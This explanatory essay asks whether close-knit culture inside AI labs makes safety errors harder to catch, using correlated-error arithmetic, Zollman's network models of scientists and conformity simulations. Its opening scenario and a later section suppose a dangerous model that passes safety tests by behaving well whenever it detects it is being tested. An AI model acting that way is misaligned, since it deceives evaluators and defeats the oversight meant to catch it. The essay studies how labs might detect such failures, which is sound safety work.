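# Can a close-knit culture inside an AI lab make safety errors harder to catch?

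## What cohesion means and how a group can share a mistake

AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour before releasing them. A lab's judgement that a model is safe depends on those tests and on the people who design and interpret them. Suppose the staff of one lab agree that a certain test would reveal a dangerous model. The model passes, and the lab releases it. The model is dangerous, but the test could not have revealed this because the model behaves well whenever it detects that it is being tested. Several capable people reviewed the plan and the results, and none of them caught the mistake because they all held the same wrong belief about what the test could do.

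People who share beliefs, talk constantly and care about one mission may settle early on a mistaken belief and then stop checking it. They may also pass on bad news within the hour and trust each other enough to tell a colleague that a test is no good. These possibilities call for opposite remedies, because a lab that loosened its ties to encourage more checking could lose that speed and candor.

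The belief about the test is an example of a *safety assumption*, a belief on which a lab's judgement that a system is safe depends. Many such assumptions are built into the safety methods themselves. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines when each of seven safety techniques would fail. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer, relies on raters recognising good answers. Representation engineering, which steers a model by altering its internal activity, might fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable counterpart inside the model. Training by debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, depends on the truth being easier to argue for than a falsehood. A researcher who uses one of these methods every day may seldom be prompted to question the assumptions behind it.

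*Dissent* is disagreement voiced to people who could act on it. A researcher who doubts the test and keeps the doubt to herself has not dissented, and the lab decides as it would have if she had agreed. *Premature consensus* is agreement that a group reaches before it has tested the alternatives well enough. It is hard to recognise at the time because it looks like any other agreement, and a lab does have to agree on something eventually. Wu and O'Connor describe the same tension among scientists in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (2022). Scientists who all run the same tests may miss what other tests would have shown, but whatever keeps their beliefs or methods different can also delay agreement on a theory that works. The ideal is *transient diversity*, in which differences in belief or method last long enough for people to test the alternatives, then give way to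 agreement. The philosopher Kevin Zollman drew this idea from models of scientists who share results.

### Three things inside one word

Social scientists have studied cohesion since the 1930s without agreeing on what it is. Friedkin (2004), in *Social Cohesion*, attributes the confusion mainly to the growing number of definitions. The psychologist Leon Festinger defined cohesion as the combined effect of all the forces that keep members in a group, while others have measured loyalty, liking, turnover or consensus. Friedkin objects that researchers who combine these can no longer ask whether one causes another, or whether they have different effects. He suggests that investigators might do better not to call any single measure "cohesion". For an AI lab, at least three components need to be separated.

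*Homogeneity* is how far members hold the same beliefs and use the same methods. People with a common vocabulary can check each other's work in detail without repeatedly arguing about first principles, but they are also likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge and methods. A demographically diverse group can still be homogeneous in this sense, because researchers from a dozen countries may all have learned the same tests from the same few papers.

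*Density* is the share of possible communication links in a group that are in use. Ten people form 45 pairs, so if nine pairs talk regularly, the density is 20%. In a dense group, an odd result soon reaches the one colleague who knows what it means. A confident misreading of that result also spreads quickly, perhaps before anyone else has looked at the data. Density doesn't measure how the links are arranged. Moody and White (2003) point out in *Structural Cohesion and Embeddedness* that moving a single link can cut some members off without changing the number of links, and that a group whose links all run through one leader is fragile. Nine links among ten people could form a chain, or they could connect nine researchers only to a director. The density is the same, but in the second group a warning goes no further if the director discounts it.

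*Identification* is how far members treat the group and its mission as part of who they are. Ashforth, Harrison and Corley (2008), in *Identification in Organizations*, describe its core as the thought "I am A", together with the value and feeling a person attaches to being A. Their review links identification to effort, cooperation and information sharing. It also warns that people who identify too strongly may trust other members automatically, suppress dissent when doubt is called for, and lose the ability to question whether the organisation is behaving ethically. Groupthink, the idea that close groups come to value agreement over accuracy, draws on similar worries.

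What people identify with also matters. A researcher may be attached to the lab, her team, her profession or the goal of safe AI, and these attachments usually don't conflict. But when a decision by the lab seems to endanger the goal, attachment to the goal is a reason to speak up, while attachment to the lab may be a reason not to. A survey finding of "strong commitment to the mission" could reflect either one.

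The components of cohesion can also produce one another. According to Friedkin, people who are drawn to a group may become more open to its members' opinions, and if everyone is open to influence and it can travel between all pairs of members, the group ends up near consensus. A lab could therefore hire people who disagree, and they could come to agree within a year. Detecting this change requires measuring the components separately. Moody and White also call for this in research on solidarity, where they distinguish members' sense of belonging from the ties that an observer can see.

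*How to Make the Team*, by Reagans, Zuckerman and McEvily, sets out an argument that demographic diversity affects work teams in two opposing ways. It should reduce the ties inside a team, because people bond more easily with others like themselves, and widen the team's outside contacts, because different members know different people. Since inside ties and outside contacts both ought to help the team, the net effect of diversity could be good, bad or nil. Differences of belief are not the same as differences of background, but a lab that hires outsiders for their fresh views could run into the same problem if the newcomers see what others miss but have nobody to tell.

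### How five reviewers can miss the same flaw

A *correlated error* is a mistake that several people make for the same reason, so they don't catch it in each other's work. Such errors affect a safety review more than one might expect.

Suppose five reviewers look for flaws in a lab's safety tests. Each misses 30% of flaws, and a flaw gets through only if all five miss it. If they err independently, the chance of that is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Now suppose that 20% of flaws fall in a blind spot that all five share, and that each reviewer independently misses 12.5% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the chance that all five miss a flaw is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵, or about 20%. The panel lets through about eighty times as many flaws, and no one could detect the change from the reviewers' individual miss rates.

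| Number of reviewers | Flaws all of them miss, if errors are independent | Flaws all of them miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.25% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.16% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.002% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.000% |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) gives the general formula, which it applies to AI systems that audit other AI systems built from the same components. The share of faults that escape is *b* + (1 − *b*) × *q*ᵏ, where *b* is the share of faults in the common blind spot, *q* is the chance that a reviewer misses any other fault, and *k* is the number of reviewers. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change *b*. Two reviewers whose errors are independent, and who together miss 9% of faults, therefore do better than a hundred who share a blind spot of more than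 9%.

Even a poor reviewer can be valuable if she errs for different reasons. If a sixth person joins the panel and misses half of all flaws, whether or not they fall in the blind spot, she cuts the flaws that get through from 20% to 10%, even though she is a worse reviewer than any of the other five. A sixth insider would make almost no difference. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that researchers should often favour a less reliable safety technique if it fails under different conditions from the rest. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, and 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

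People can share a blind spot without talking to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) discusses voters who have no influence on one another but still err together because common causes affect them all. They may have seen the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts, methods and hypotheses, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. In a lab, the common causes might be one set of test results, one picture of what a dangerous model looks like, and one exhausting week before a release. Asking reviewers to write their reports separately would stop them from copying each other's mistakes, but it wouldn't correct an assumption they all already held.

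A group can share a mistake without cohesion being the cause, because some flaws are harder to see than others, and strangers would miss those together too. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that programs written separately to the same specification fail independently only if every input that comes up is equally likely to make them fail. Otherwise, the chance that two of them fail together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs. For the reviewers with the blind spot, that is 0.09 + 0.1225 = 0.2125, which matches the table's figure for two reviewers. The formula is the same whether the difficulty lies in the flaw or in the reviewers' common training. So a mistake that everyone in a lab made is weak evidence against its culture until we know whether outsiders with the same information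 would have made it too.

The arithmetic also depends on reviewers reporting every flaw they spot. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, rather than measure, a reporting probability of 0.6 for an internal audit team. At that rate, each of the five reviewers who err independently still spots 70% of flaws but reports only 42% (0.7 × 0.6). If they also stay silent independently of one another, 6.6% of flaws get past all five, up from 0.24%. Homogeneity seems most likely to affect what reviewers notice, and identification what they are willing to say, so a lab might fix one of these problems and still have the other.

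### Other reasons why errors go uncaught

A close-knit lab can also miss an error for reasons unrelated to its cohesion. Three of these need checking in every case.

Commercial incentives can also explain why a lab releases a flawed model. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make sure a system is safe, which is often some performance. The higher the tax, the stronger the incentive to skip the safety work. Staff may understand the flaw perfectly well. If money is the cause, a quarrelsome, loosely connected staff facing the same deadline would probably have released the model too.

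Authority works differently, because someone does object and a person with the power to decide overrules them. Ashforth and colleagues give the example of an accountant who falsifies the books against her own principles, under strong pressure from a manager. A written objection made before the decision is good evidence that not everyone in the group missed the problem. Cohesion may still have contributed, since the manager may have dismissed the objection because everyone else in the room shared the same assumption.

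Secrecy keeps evidence from people who could have used it. It differs from low density, though the two can look alike from the outside, because someone has chosen to withhold the information. More conversation among the people who already have it would not help. Partial disclosure can have the same effect. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a record may be genuine and safe from tampering and still cover only part of what happened. An outside reviewer who took such a record as complete could endorse a lab's conclusion without sharing any of its beliefs.

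These causes interact with cohesion and with each other. Confidentiality rules may leave employees with only their colleagues to talk to, and generous pay may deepen their attachment to the firm. Ghanem and Al-Bander address a similar problem by grading an auditor separately on who controls it, which components it shares with the system under review, and whether anyone could have altered its evidence. The lowest grade counts as the overall grade, so an auditor that thinks independently but sees only records the lab could have altered still gets a low grade. To attribute a missed error to cohesion alone, one would want a case, probably a rare one, in which people had the evidence, were free to object and had no financial reason to keep quiet, but still raised no objection.

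The evidence on AI labs' cultures has to be read alongside formal models of scientists, experiments on groups, research on loyalty and dissent, and the investigations of NASA's two shuttle accidents. The lab evidence consists of a staff survey at Anthropic, which outside reviewers later examined, and disputes at OpenAI over testers' doubts and the dismissal of three safety researchers.

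## Zollman's model of scientists who share their results

In a computer simulation, a researcher can change how many members of a group share results with each other and nothing else, which nobody can do with a real lab. The scientists in Zollman's simulations have no loyalty to each other, no manager and no reason to hide a bad result, and they reason sensibly from the evidence they see. Under some conditions, they still end up wrong more often when everyone sees all the results. So a group can agree too early even without the social pressures that people usually blame for it.

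### Two methods and a choice between them

The model is a type of bandit problem, named after slot machines, which are nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler faces two machines that pay out at different rates. She can learn a machine's rate only by playing it, and each coin she spends on one machine is no longer available for the other. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes this as a trade-off between exploring the options and exploiting whichever seems best so far.

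Bala and Goyal (1996), in *Learning from Neighbors*, a working paper that the two economists published in 1998, gave this problem to a whole society. Their people might be farmers who can plant a familiar crop or a new one. In the simplest version, the old crop succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds either somewhat more than half the time or somewhat less, and nobody knows which. Each round then has four steps:

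1. Each person uses the option that currently looks better to her.
2. She sees how it turned out.
3. She also sees what her neighbours used and how that turned out. Her neighbours are the people she has links to, wherever they live.
4. She revises her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and the next round begins.

The people in this model are less clever than they could be. They never try an option they think is worse just to learn about it, and they learn only from the outcomes of their neighbours' choices, not from the choices themselves. Bala and Goyal made both assumptions partly to keep the mathematics manageable.

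Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, replaced the farmers with medical researchers who have an old treatment that they understand well and a new one that they don't. In a small example, four researchers put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it more likely than not, so only they test it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both get a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. The chance that both get such a result is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Each result multiplies a researcher's odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6. After seeing both results, the most optimistic researcher has fallen from 0.66 to 0.46, so all four now use the old treatment. If she had seen only her own result, she would have fallen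 to about 0.56 and run another test.

Once all four researchers have gone back to the old treatment, nobody produces any more evidence about the new one. The old treatment works equally often whether the new one is better or worse, so further results from it can't change the researchers' beliefs about the new one, even if they report every result honestly for a century.

The group can permanently settle on the wrong treatment only when the new one is better and the group tries it too little. When the new treatment is worse, the people who use it keep generating evidence against it until they give it up, and Zollman notes that the group is then sure to end up with the right one.

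### One bad round for six scientists

Zollman published a second version of the model in 2010, in which scientists consider every success rate from 0 to 1 instead of just two. Each scientist's belief is a *Beta distribution*, a curve over the possible rates whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. It is easiest to read α as a count of successes and β as a count of failures, some of them imaginary, since the starting values stand for a hunch and not for data. Her estimate of the success rate is α / (α + β). If she then sees *s* successes in *n* trials, her new estimate is

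(α + *s*) / (α + β + *n*)

or prior successes plus observed successes, divided by prior trials plus observed trials. Scientists in the 2010 version are unsure about both methods, but the arithmetic is simpler if everyone knows that the old method works half the time.

Suppose six scientists all start with a Beta(4,3) belief about the new method, as if each had already seen four successes in seven trials. Their estimate of 4/7, or 0.571, is above 0.5, so each tests the new method ten times. One is unlucky and gets one success, while the other five get five each. What happens next depends on who sees whose results. In a *complete network* everyone sees everyone's, while in a *ring* each scientist sees only her own and those of her two neighbours.

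| Who | Successes and trials seen | New estimate | Next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network: all six | 26 of 60 | 30/67 = 0.448 | Old method |
| Ring: the unlucky scientist and her two neighbours | 11 of 30 | 15/37 = 0.405 | Old method |
| Ring: the other three | 15 of 30 | 19/37 = 0.514 | New method |

In the complete network, work on the new method stops after one round. In the ring, three scientists carry on because they haven't heard the bad news.

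Nobody in the complete network has reasoned badly, since sixty trials are better evidence than thirty, and these sixty do suggest that the new method is worse. The three who keep testing it in the ring are less well informed. They are wasting their time if the new method is in fact worse, but if it is better, they are the only people who can find that out.

If the new method's true success rate is 0.6, and everyone who tests it from now on gets exactly six successes in ten, the unlucky scientist's neighbours will return to it. Each of them sees one colleague's results per round, and after four more rounds their estimates reach 39/77, or 0.506. The unlucky scientist sees only these two neighbours' results, and after two rounds of them she also reaches 39/77 and returns to the new method. In the complete network, the estimate is still 30/67.

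Sharing results makes each scientist more reliable, because more evidence protects her from her own bad luck. If the method's true success rate is 0.6, a scientist working alone would drop it after the first round about 17% of the time, compared with about 10% in the ring and 4.5% in the complete network. But in the complete network the six drop the method together or not at all, so 4.5% is also the chance that the whole group abandons it at once. Errors in the ring are more common but less correlated. Two scientists on opposite sides see entirely different trials, so the chance that both drop the method is 0.097 × 0.097, or 0.9%, and the chance that all six do can't be higher.

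Bala and Goyal proved a general result of this kind. They call two people "locally independent" if no one is in both of their neighbourhoods. Suppose a society contains *m* people who are all locally independent of one another, and each is optimistic enough to have at least a probability λ of never giving up on the better option. Then the chance that the society settles on a worse option is at most (1 − λ)ᵐ, which has the same form as the chance that *m* independent reviewers all miss a flaw. One persistent person is enough if chains of links connect everyone, because all members then get the same payoff in the long run. Her neighbours see her results and eventually adopt the better option, and their neighbours then do the same.

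In Bala and Goyal's example of how extra links can ruin this, infinitely many people stand in a line. Each sees the results of the person on either side, and everyone also sees the results of the same five people, called the Royal Family. The new option succeeds 60% of the time if it is the better one and 40% of the time if it isn't. Everyone starts out mildly in favour of it, with a probability between 0.5 and 0.69 that it is better. It is better, but suppose all five members of the Royal Family fail in the first round, which has a chance of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Everyone sees those five failures and at most three successes from themselves and their neighbours, which is enough to make the entire population give up on the new option. Infinitely many people have just tried it, most of them successfully, but each sees only a handful of the results. Without the Royal Family, the same society is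 certain to settle on the better option.

### Speed against reliability

Real groups are finite, so Zollman simulated groups of up to ten scientists arranged in a ring, a complete network or a wheel, which is a ring with one member at the hub who exchanges results with everyone. In a group of ten, the ring has a density of 22%, the wheel about 40% and the complete network 100%. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports that the old method succeeds with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.501, and that each scientist runs 1,000 trials of her chosen method per round. Starting beliefs were random. A run ended when everyone was using the old method or everyone was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better. Zollman did 10,000 runs for each arrangement and size.

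With a difference of 0.001, the better method gives on average one extra success per thousand trials, while chance alone commonly moves the total by 15 or so in either direction. One scientist's round therefore provides almost no evidence about which method is better, and misleading rounds are nearly as common as helpful ones.

The ring was the most reliable arrangement, followed by the wheel and then the complete network. In groups of ten, scientists in a ring found the better method in about 97% of runs, compared with about 89% for those in a complete network. Rosenstock and colleagues call this gap the *Zollman effect*, though they find it shrinks or disappears when the methods are easier to tell apart. Zollman warned against taking the absolute percentages too seriously because they change with the payoffs.

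Because three arrangements are too few to generalise from, Zollman also ran every possible network of three to six people. Density predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape, and denser networks did worse. Clustering, the extent to which a person's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, lowered success further. Inequality in the number of links was unrelated to success. The person at the wheel's hub does harm by adding links to the network, rather than by having more links than everyone else, as the Royal Family might suggest. Giving everyone else as many links as she has makes the group even less reliable. This doesn't show that it is safe for every warning to pass through one director, because Zollman's hub shares only her own results and can't withhold anyone else's.

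To see why density matters, Zollman compared the complete network of six scientists with the most reliable network of that size, which was sparser. When the new method did worse than expected, about four times as many people switched away from it in the complete network. When only one person was still using the new method, the chance that nobody would be using it a round later was almost three times as high in the complete network. Constant exposure to the same results had left everyone's beliefs there so close to the point of switching that one more disappointing result could make them abandon the new method.

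Sparse networks are slow because they delay the spread of good results as well as misleading ones. Across all the six-person networks, the success rate ranged from roughly 80% to 90%, while the average time to reach the right answer ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand. The tradeoff can be much worse in larger groups. For 100 scientists with the same payoffs, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring succeeded every time, an improvement of less than one percentage point, but took 1,977 rounds, almost a hundred times as long.

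Zollman suggests that connected groups are better where speed is very important or where people's first estimates are probably close to the truth, and that more isolated groups are better where accuracy matters above all else. A safety team might want either, depending on the problem. It needs to agree quickly on what is wrong if a released model is already doing harm, but it can take longer to decide which tests to rely on for the next five years.

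### Stubborn scientists

The 2010 version of the model includes an alternative to withholding results from people, which is to let everyone see all the results but make them harder to persuade.

The larger α and β are in a Beta distribution, the more evidence it takes to change the belief. A scientist with a Beta(40,30) belief has the same estimate as one with Beta(4,3), 0.571, but holds it as firmly as if she had seen seventy trials instead of seven. If all six scientists in the example start with this belief in the complete network and have the same bad round, their new estimate is 66/130, or 0.508, so they all go on testing.

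The group may need only one such person. Suppose that five scientists hold Beta(4,3), and the sixth, who is one of those with five successes in ten, is an enthusiast with Beta(12,3), an initial estimate of 0.8. After the bad round the five fall to 0.448 and give up, while she falls to 38/75, or 0.507, and continues. If she then gets six successes in ten each round, everybody sees them. After four rounds the other five reach 54/107, or 0.505, and all return at once. In the ring, the last scientist took six rounds to come back. On these numbers, a dense group with one stubborn member recovers faster than a sparse group of moderate ones. (An enthusiast for a bad method would have cost the group very little, since the other five could have got on with the old one.)

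Zollman's 2010 simulations tested stubbornness more systematically, using groups of seven scientists. He drew each scientist's α and β at random and raised the maximum from 4 into the thousands. With maximums up to about 1,000, the ring still did best and the complete network worst. Around 3,000, the three arrangements performed almost equally. Above that, the order reversed, and the complete network did best by a wide margin. Its scientists no longer settled on a method too quickly, and they still received enough evidence to change their minds eventually. Many of the sparse groups had not agreed on any method after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure.

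Either stubbornness or sparse communication can keep scientists pursuing an alternative, but with both, they may still be defending it long after the evidence has turned against it. Suppose the new method is worse, with a success rate of 0.45, and six scientists each start with a Beta(4000,3000) belief about it. They need to see 10,000 trials at that rate before their estimate falls to 0.5, whereas with Beta(4,3) beliefs they would need only ten. If each scientist runs ten trials per round, seeing 10,000 trials takes 167 rounds in the complete network and 334 in the ring, where each scientist sees half as many trials per round.

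Zollman therefore argues that diversity should be transient. The complete network of easily persuaded scientists loses its diversity before anyone has tested the alternatives properly, while the ring of stubborn scientists never loses it. The need for some temporary diversity is among the most robust results in this family of models. Rosenstock and colleagues, who otherwise doubt how far the models generalise, found that it held in every model they examined.

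### From the model to an AI lab

In a lab, the old method of looking for dangerous behaviour might be a set of behavioural tests that staff have run for years, and the new one a technique for examining a model's internal activity for signs of deception. To score them, researchers could hide flaws in practice models and count how many a colleague finds with each method. Suppose the new technique does badly in its first month by chance. The results go into a channel that the whole lab reads, everyone sensibly concludes that the technique is weak, and nobody works on it the following quarter. Two years later, colleagues tell new staff that the lab tried the technique and it doesn't work.

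That belief is the kind of untested safety assumption the model explains best. Some evidence once supported it, but no more has come in since, and the lab's normal work won't produce any. A newcomer who asked how many trials it was based on would help the group.

The assumption that a behavioural test would expose a dangerous model can go uncorrected in a similar way. Suppose a safe model passes the test 95% of the time, and a dangerous model that recognises the test also passes 95% of the time. A pass then doesn't change the probability that the model is dangerous, just as Zollman's researchers learned nothing about the new treatment from another success with the old one. The lab could run the test on every model it builds, circulate all the results and mistake a long list of passes for a track record. In one respect the lab would be worse off than the researchers, who knew how well their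 old treatment worked.

Some of the model's other assumptions fit a lab badly. Its scientists choose their own work and switch methods as soon as their beliefs change. In a lab, managers often decide who works on what, so six researchers might all privately favour the neglected technique while spending their days on the standard tests. But a manager can also assign two people to the technique, whatever anyone thinks of it, and share all their results. This would serve the same purpose as the enthusiast without requiring anybody to be unreasonable. Zollman attributes a similar solution to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who proposed rewarding scientists for pursuing theories they doubt. Zollman objects that such scientists no longer follow their own best judgement about what is true, but that may not be a problem for a lab that pays people to run particular experiments.

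Incentives could also make density more harmful than it is in Zollman's simulations. His scientists never skip a test because they expect someone else to run it. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) analyses a two-period bandit problem in which people do reason this way. Better-connected people learn more from each other's experiments, so each has less reason to experiment herself, and the group produces less new knowledge even though it spreads existing knowledge better. In a lab where everybody reads everybody's results, a tedious test of a basic assumption is easy to leave to another team.

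Another problem is that the simulated groups have no deadline, so a run lasts as long as it needs to. If one round stood for a week of experiments, the ring of 100 scientists would take 38 years to agree. A lab that releases a model in eight weeks gets only eight rounds, so what matters is what its staff believe by then. If they kept their results from each other for that long, they could still disagree at the release date and have no time left to resolve it. Someone would then have to decide which side was right, which Zollman's scientists never have to do.

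Labs also have few clear trials, whereas in Zollman's simulations every trial is plainly a success or a failure and each scientist runs a thousand per round. Evidence about how a very capable model behaves when it thinks nobody is watching may consist of a few dozen transcripts, and two competent people can disagree about whether one of them shows deception. The shortage of data probably makes Zollman's model more relevant, since misleading runs of results are more common in small samples. But the ambiguity makes it less relevant, because his scientists all read a result in the same way, and so the model can't be used to study what happens when colleagues with the same training all misread it in the same way. His simulations vary density and, through the starting beliefs, one part of homogeneity, but they don't include identification.

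The links in Zollman's model carry results, not opinions, so how densely connected a lab is in his sense depends on who reads whose data, which a count of messages or meetings wouldn't show. Staff who talk all day but share only their conclusions are not a complete network. If five people in a meeting repeat one colleague's verdict on a technique, a listener may count it as five pieces of evidence, whereas Zollman's scientists count each trial once.

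Finally, the success rates in Zollman's model never change, whereas a lab's AI models do. A test that worked on last year's AI model may fail on this year's, and then the staff have to abandon a consensus that used to be correct. Dense links may help them do so. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (2026) describes simulations with 24 scientists in which the evidence changes after 80 observations. From then on, four scientists attend to all the evidence, while the other twenty almost ignore two of its three components. The revised view spread to the twenty faster in a complete network and in a wheel with a well-informed hub than in a network of separate clusters. In the ring, it was still spreading when the simulation stopped after 600 updates.

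## When the model's result holds, weakens or reverses

Zollman's scientists did better with fewer links when one method succeeded 50.1% of the time and the other 50%. Many real choices aren't that close. Rosenstock and colleagues re-ran the simulation with success rates for the better method from 50.1% to 70%, with 1 to 6,000 trials per scientist per round, and with groups of 4 to 100. They ran each setting at least 10,000 times. The ring never did detectably worse than the complete network, but over most of that range it did no better, and it was always slower.

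For groups of ten running 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage disappears quickly as the difference between the methods' success rates grows. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the binomial distribution, help explain why. A result "points the wrong way" if the better method succeeds in fewer than half of the trials.

| Success rate of the better method | Ring's advantage over the complete network | Chance that one scientist's round points the wrong way | Chance that ten scientists' pooled round does |
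|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | about 8 percentage points | 46% | 42% |
| 0.51 | under 2 points | 25% | 2% |
| 0.525 | none | 5% | less than one in a million |

At 0.501, pooling ten people's results is barely better than relying on one person's, so everyone in a complete network gets the same nearly random signal. At 0.525, pooling almost eliminates misleading rounds, so there is almost nothing left for sparse links to protect against.

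The advantage also grew when scientists ran fewer trials per round, and it shrank in larger groups, which collect more data in total. All three conditions leave a group with too little data for the size of the difference. As a result, the Zollman effect was strongest in the groups that took longest to agree.

Rosenstock and colleagues point out that the resulting practical advice, to share less data where good data are scarce, would be odd. They prefer remedies that let everyone see all the evidence, such as having some members keep testing the less promising method, or setting a rule for how much evidence a group needs before it drops one. They are less confident than before that the effect is common in real communities, but they don't rule it out, and they mention two experiments with some evidence for something similar. Wu and O'Connor take a firmer position, arguing that limiting communication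 usually does more harm than good because a community that misjudges how hard its problem is will slow itself down needlessly.

The effect can also reverse. In a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, which Rosenstock and colleagues re-ran, eight scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse. The ring does better when they do this 5% of the time, but the complete network does better at 35%, presumably because the scientists then keep testing the alternative anyway. Connected groups also do better in a model where some members promote one view regardless of the evidence. A lab worried about a team with a commercial stake in the answer might therefore want more people to see the data.

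### Is judging an AI system's safety a hard problem?

Some features of the work suggest that it is. Only a few people in a lab may know a given technique well, and the behaviour they are looking for may be rare. Suppose one test provokes a dangerous behaviour in 2 of every 1,000 attempts on average, and another in 1 of every 1,000. If researchers make 1,000 attempts with each, the first test will provoke the behaviour more often than the second only about 61% of the time.

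Large numbers of attempts can also mislead. If the question is whether a test exposes dangerous models in general, 10,000 runs on one model are closer to one trial than to 10,000, because whatever let that model evade the test may affect every run. A lab trains only a few frontier models, so its sample for this question is tiny.

Other safety questions are much easier because researchers can plant flaws in practice models, so they know the right answers, and can automate many of the tests. Suppose a new technique finds 60% of planted flaws and the old one is known to find half. If five researchers each try the new technique on 40 flaws, each has about a 7% chance of finding fewer than half. Pooling their results cuts that chance to about 0.15%, so they should share everything.

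So the Zollman effect is unlikely to matter much when a lab compares tools whose results on practice models differ widely. It could matter more when staff decide whether results from practice models will carry over to the next real one. But a sparse group would also take longest to agree on that question, and a lab with a release date can't wait that long. Having someone continue to work on the alternative seems a better response than keeping people uninformed.

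### When people act like their neighbours

Zollman's scientists always use the method they believe in. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, dropped this assumption. Their scientists learn from results in the same way, but they also prefer to do what their neighbours do. A scientist values the old method at

*k*(*a* − *b*) + her estimate of its success rate

where *a* is the number of neighbours who used the old method in the last round, *b* is the number who used the new one, and *k* is the strength of her wish to conform. For the new method, *a* and *b* change places. She therefore picks the new method only if she thinks its success rate is higher by more than 2*k*(*a* − *b*).

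Suppose the true rates are 0.5 and 0.55, and *k* is 0.1. To go against a majority of just one among her neighbours, a scientist would need the rates to differ by 0.2, four times the real difference. She will therefore follow the majority even if she knows the exact rates. In a complete network of ten, every scientist has nine neighbours, so there is always a majority to follow. In a ring, a scientist whose two neighbours disagree is under no net pressure to conform and can follow the evidence.

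Weatherall and O'Connor simulated groups of ten with these success rates and five trials per round. Across randomly drawn networks, groups with no wish to conform settled on the better method 96% of the time. With *k* at 0.1, they did so only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The rate was still 87% in the ring but fell to 57% in the wheel, because the hub is under more pressure to conform than anyone else and also influences everyone. When the wish to conform was very weak, the networks differed little. Conformity is therefore a second way that dense links can do harm, and it can matter where the Zollman effect is slight.

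With more methods to choose from, conformist groups did about as well as random choice. At *k* = 0.5, they found the best of three methods 34% of the time and the best of five 19% of the time. Groups without conformity found the best of five more than 88% of the time.

The groups could look united when they weren't. At *k* = 1, all ten scientists used the same method in 99% of runs, but they all believed in it in only about 16%. In some of the other runs, some members knew that the other method was better but never used it, so their colleagues never saw any evidence for it. In a lab, these would be researchers who privately doubt the standard test but still run it every week, so their doubt leads to neither dissent nor data.

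Conformity does less harm when people occasionally act on their own beliefs regardless of their neighbours, or when the better method is much better. In the complete network, strong conformity combined with these independent choices could improve the group's decisions, because it slowed agreement and kept minority beliefs alive. In most other networks, conformity remained harmful.

In the model, *k* could stand for a wish to match one's colleagues, which identification might produce, but it could equally stand for fear of a manager or hope of promotion. The model therefore can't show that loyalty is the problem. It also carries results and social pressure over the same links, but a lab could separate the two. For example, everyone might read all the results while only two or three colleagues comment on each person's choice of methods. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest studying such arrangements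 but didn't simulate them.

### A like-minded minority against a wrong consensus

These simulations all begin before the group has agreed on anything. Heydari Fard (2025), in *Challenging the Consensus*, instead began with a majority that had already settled on a poor solution. Forty people occupy a grid, each with four neighbours. Thirty-two of them hold a solution worth 0.290 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other eight hold one worth 0.619. People copy a neighbour's solution if it looks better than their own, and otherwise try a small change to what they have. How good a solution looks depends equally on its real value and on local support:

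perceived value = 0.5 × real value + 0.5 × (like-minded neighbours in one's own group / 4)

If the eight are scattered, a typical one has no allies nearby, so her solution looks worth 0.31. A majority neighbour with three allies has a solution that looks worth 0.52, so she soon adopts his. Even a perfect solution wouldn't help her, because without allies a solution worth 1 looks worth only 0.5, still less than 0.52.

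If the eight sit together, a member at the edge of the cluster may have three allies and one majority neighbour. Her solution now looks worth 0.68 and the neighbour's at most 0.52, so the neighbour switches. The whole population adopted the better solution in 88% of runs when the minority was clustered and in 25% when it was scattered.

Homogeneity helps here, though under narrow conditions. Clustering made little difference while the majority was still exploring, and the minority rarely won if its own members disagreed at the start. Without pressure to conform, the minority had a reasonable chance of winning even when scattered. Clustering also slowed agreement.

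In the model, a minority with the worse solution gained almost nothing by clustering. But people in the model can see the real value of a neighbour's solution, even if conformity distorts how they weigh it. Because nobody in a lab can look up the real value of a safety test, a confident cluster with a bad test might spread it much more successfully there than in the simulation.

Even so, the result is a reason to hesitate before breaking up a team for the sake of diversity. Five researchers who agree that the standard test is flawed may persuade more colleagues if they share an office than if a manager places each of them in a different product team.

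*Talk Less to Strangers* (2024) describes a benefit of clustering before agreement too. In its simulated teams, each subgroup has its own shared knowledge, but some facts are known to only one person, and the team can identify the best option only by combining those private facts. Discussion ends as soon as everybody prefers the same option. When members talked mostly to people like themselves, the subgroups disagreed for longer, and more of the private facts came out. The teams took longer to decide but made better decisions. Heydari Fard's explorers had no private facts for a longer discussion to uncover, which may be why clustering helped them so little before agreement.

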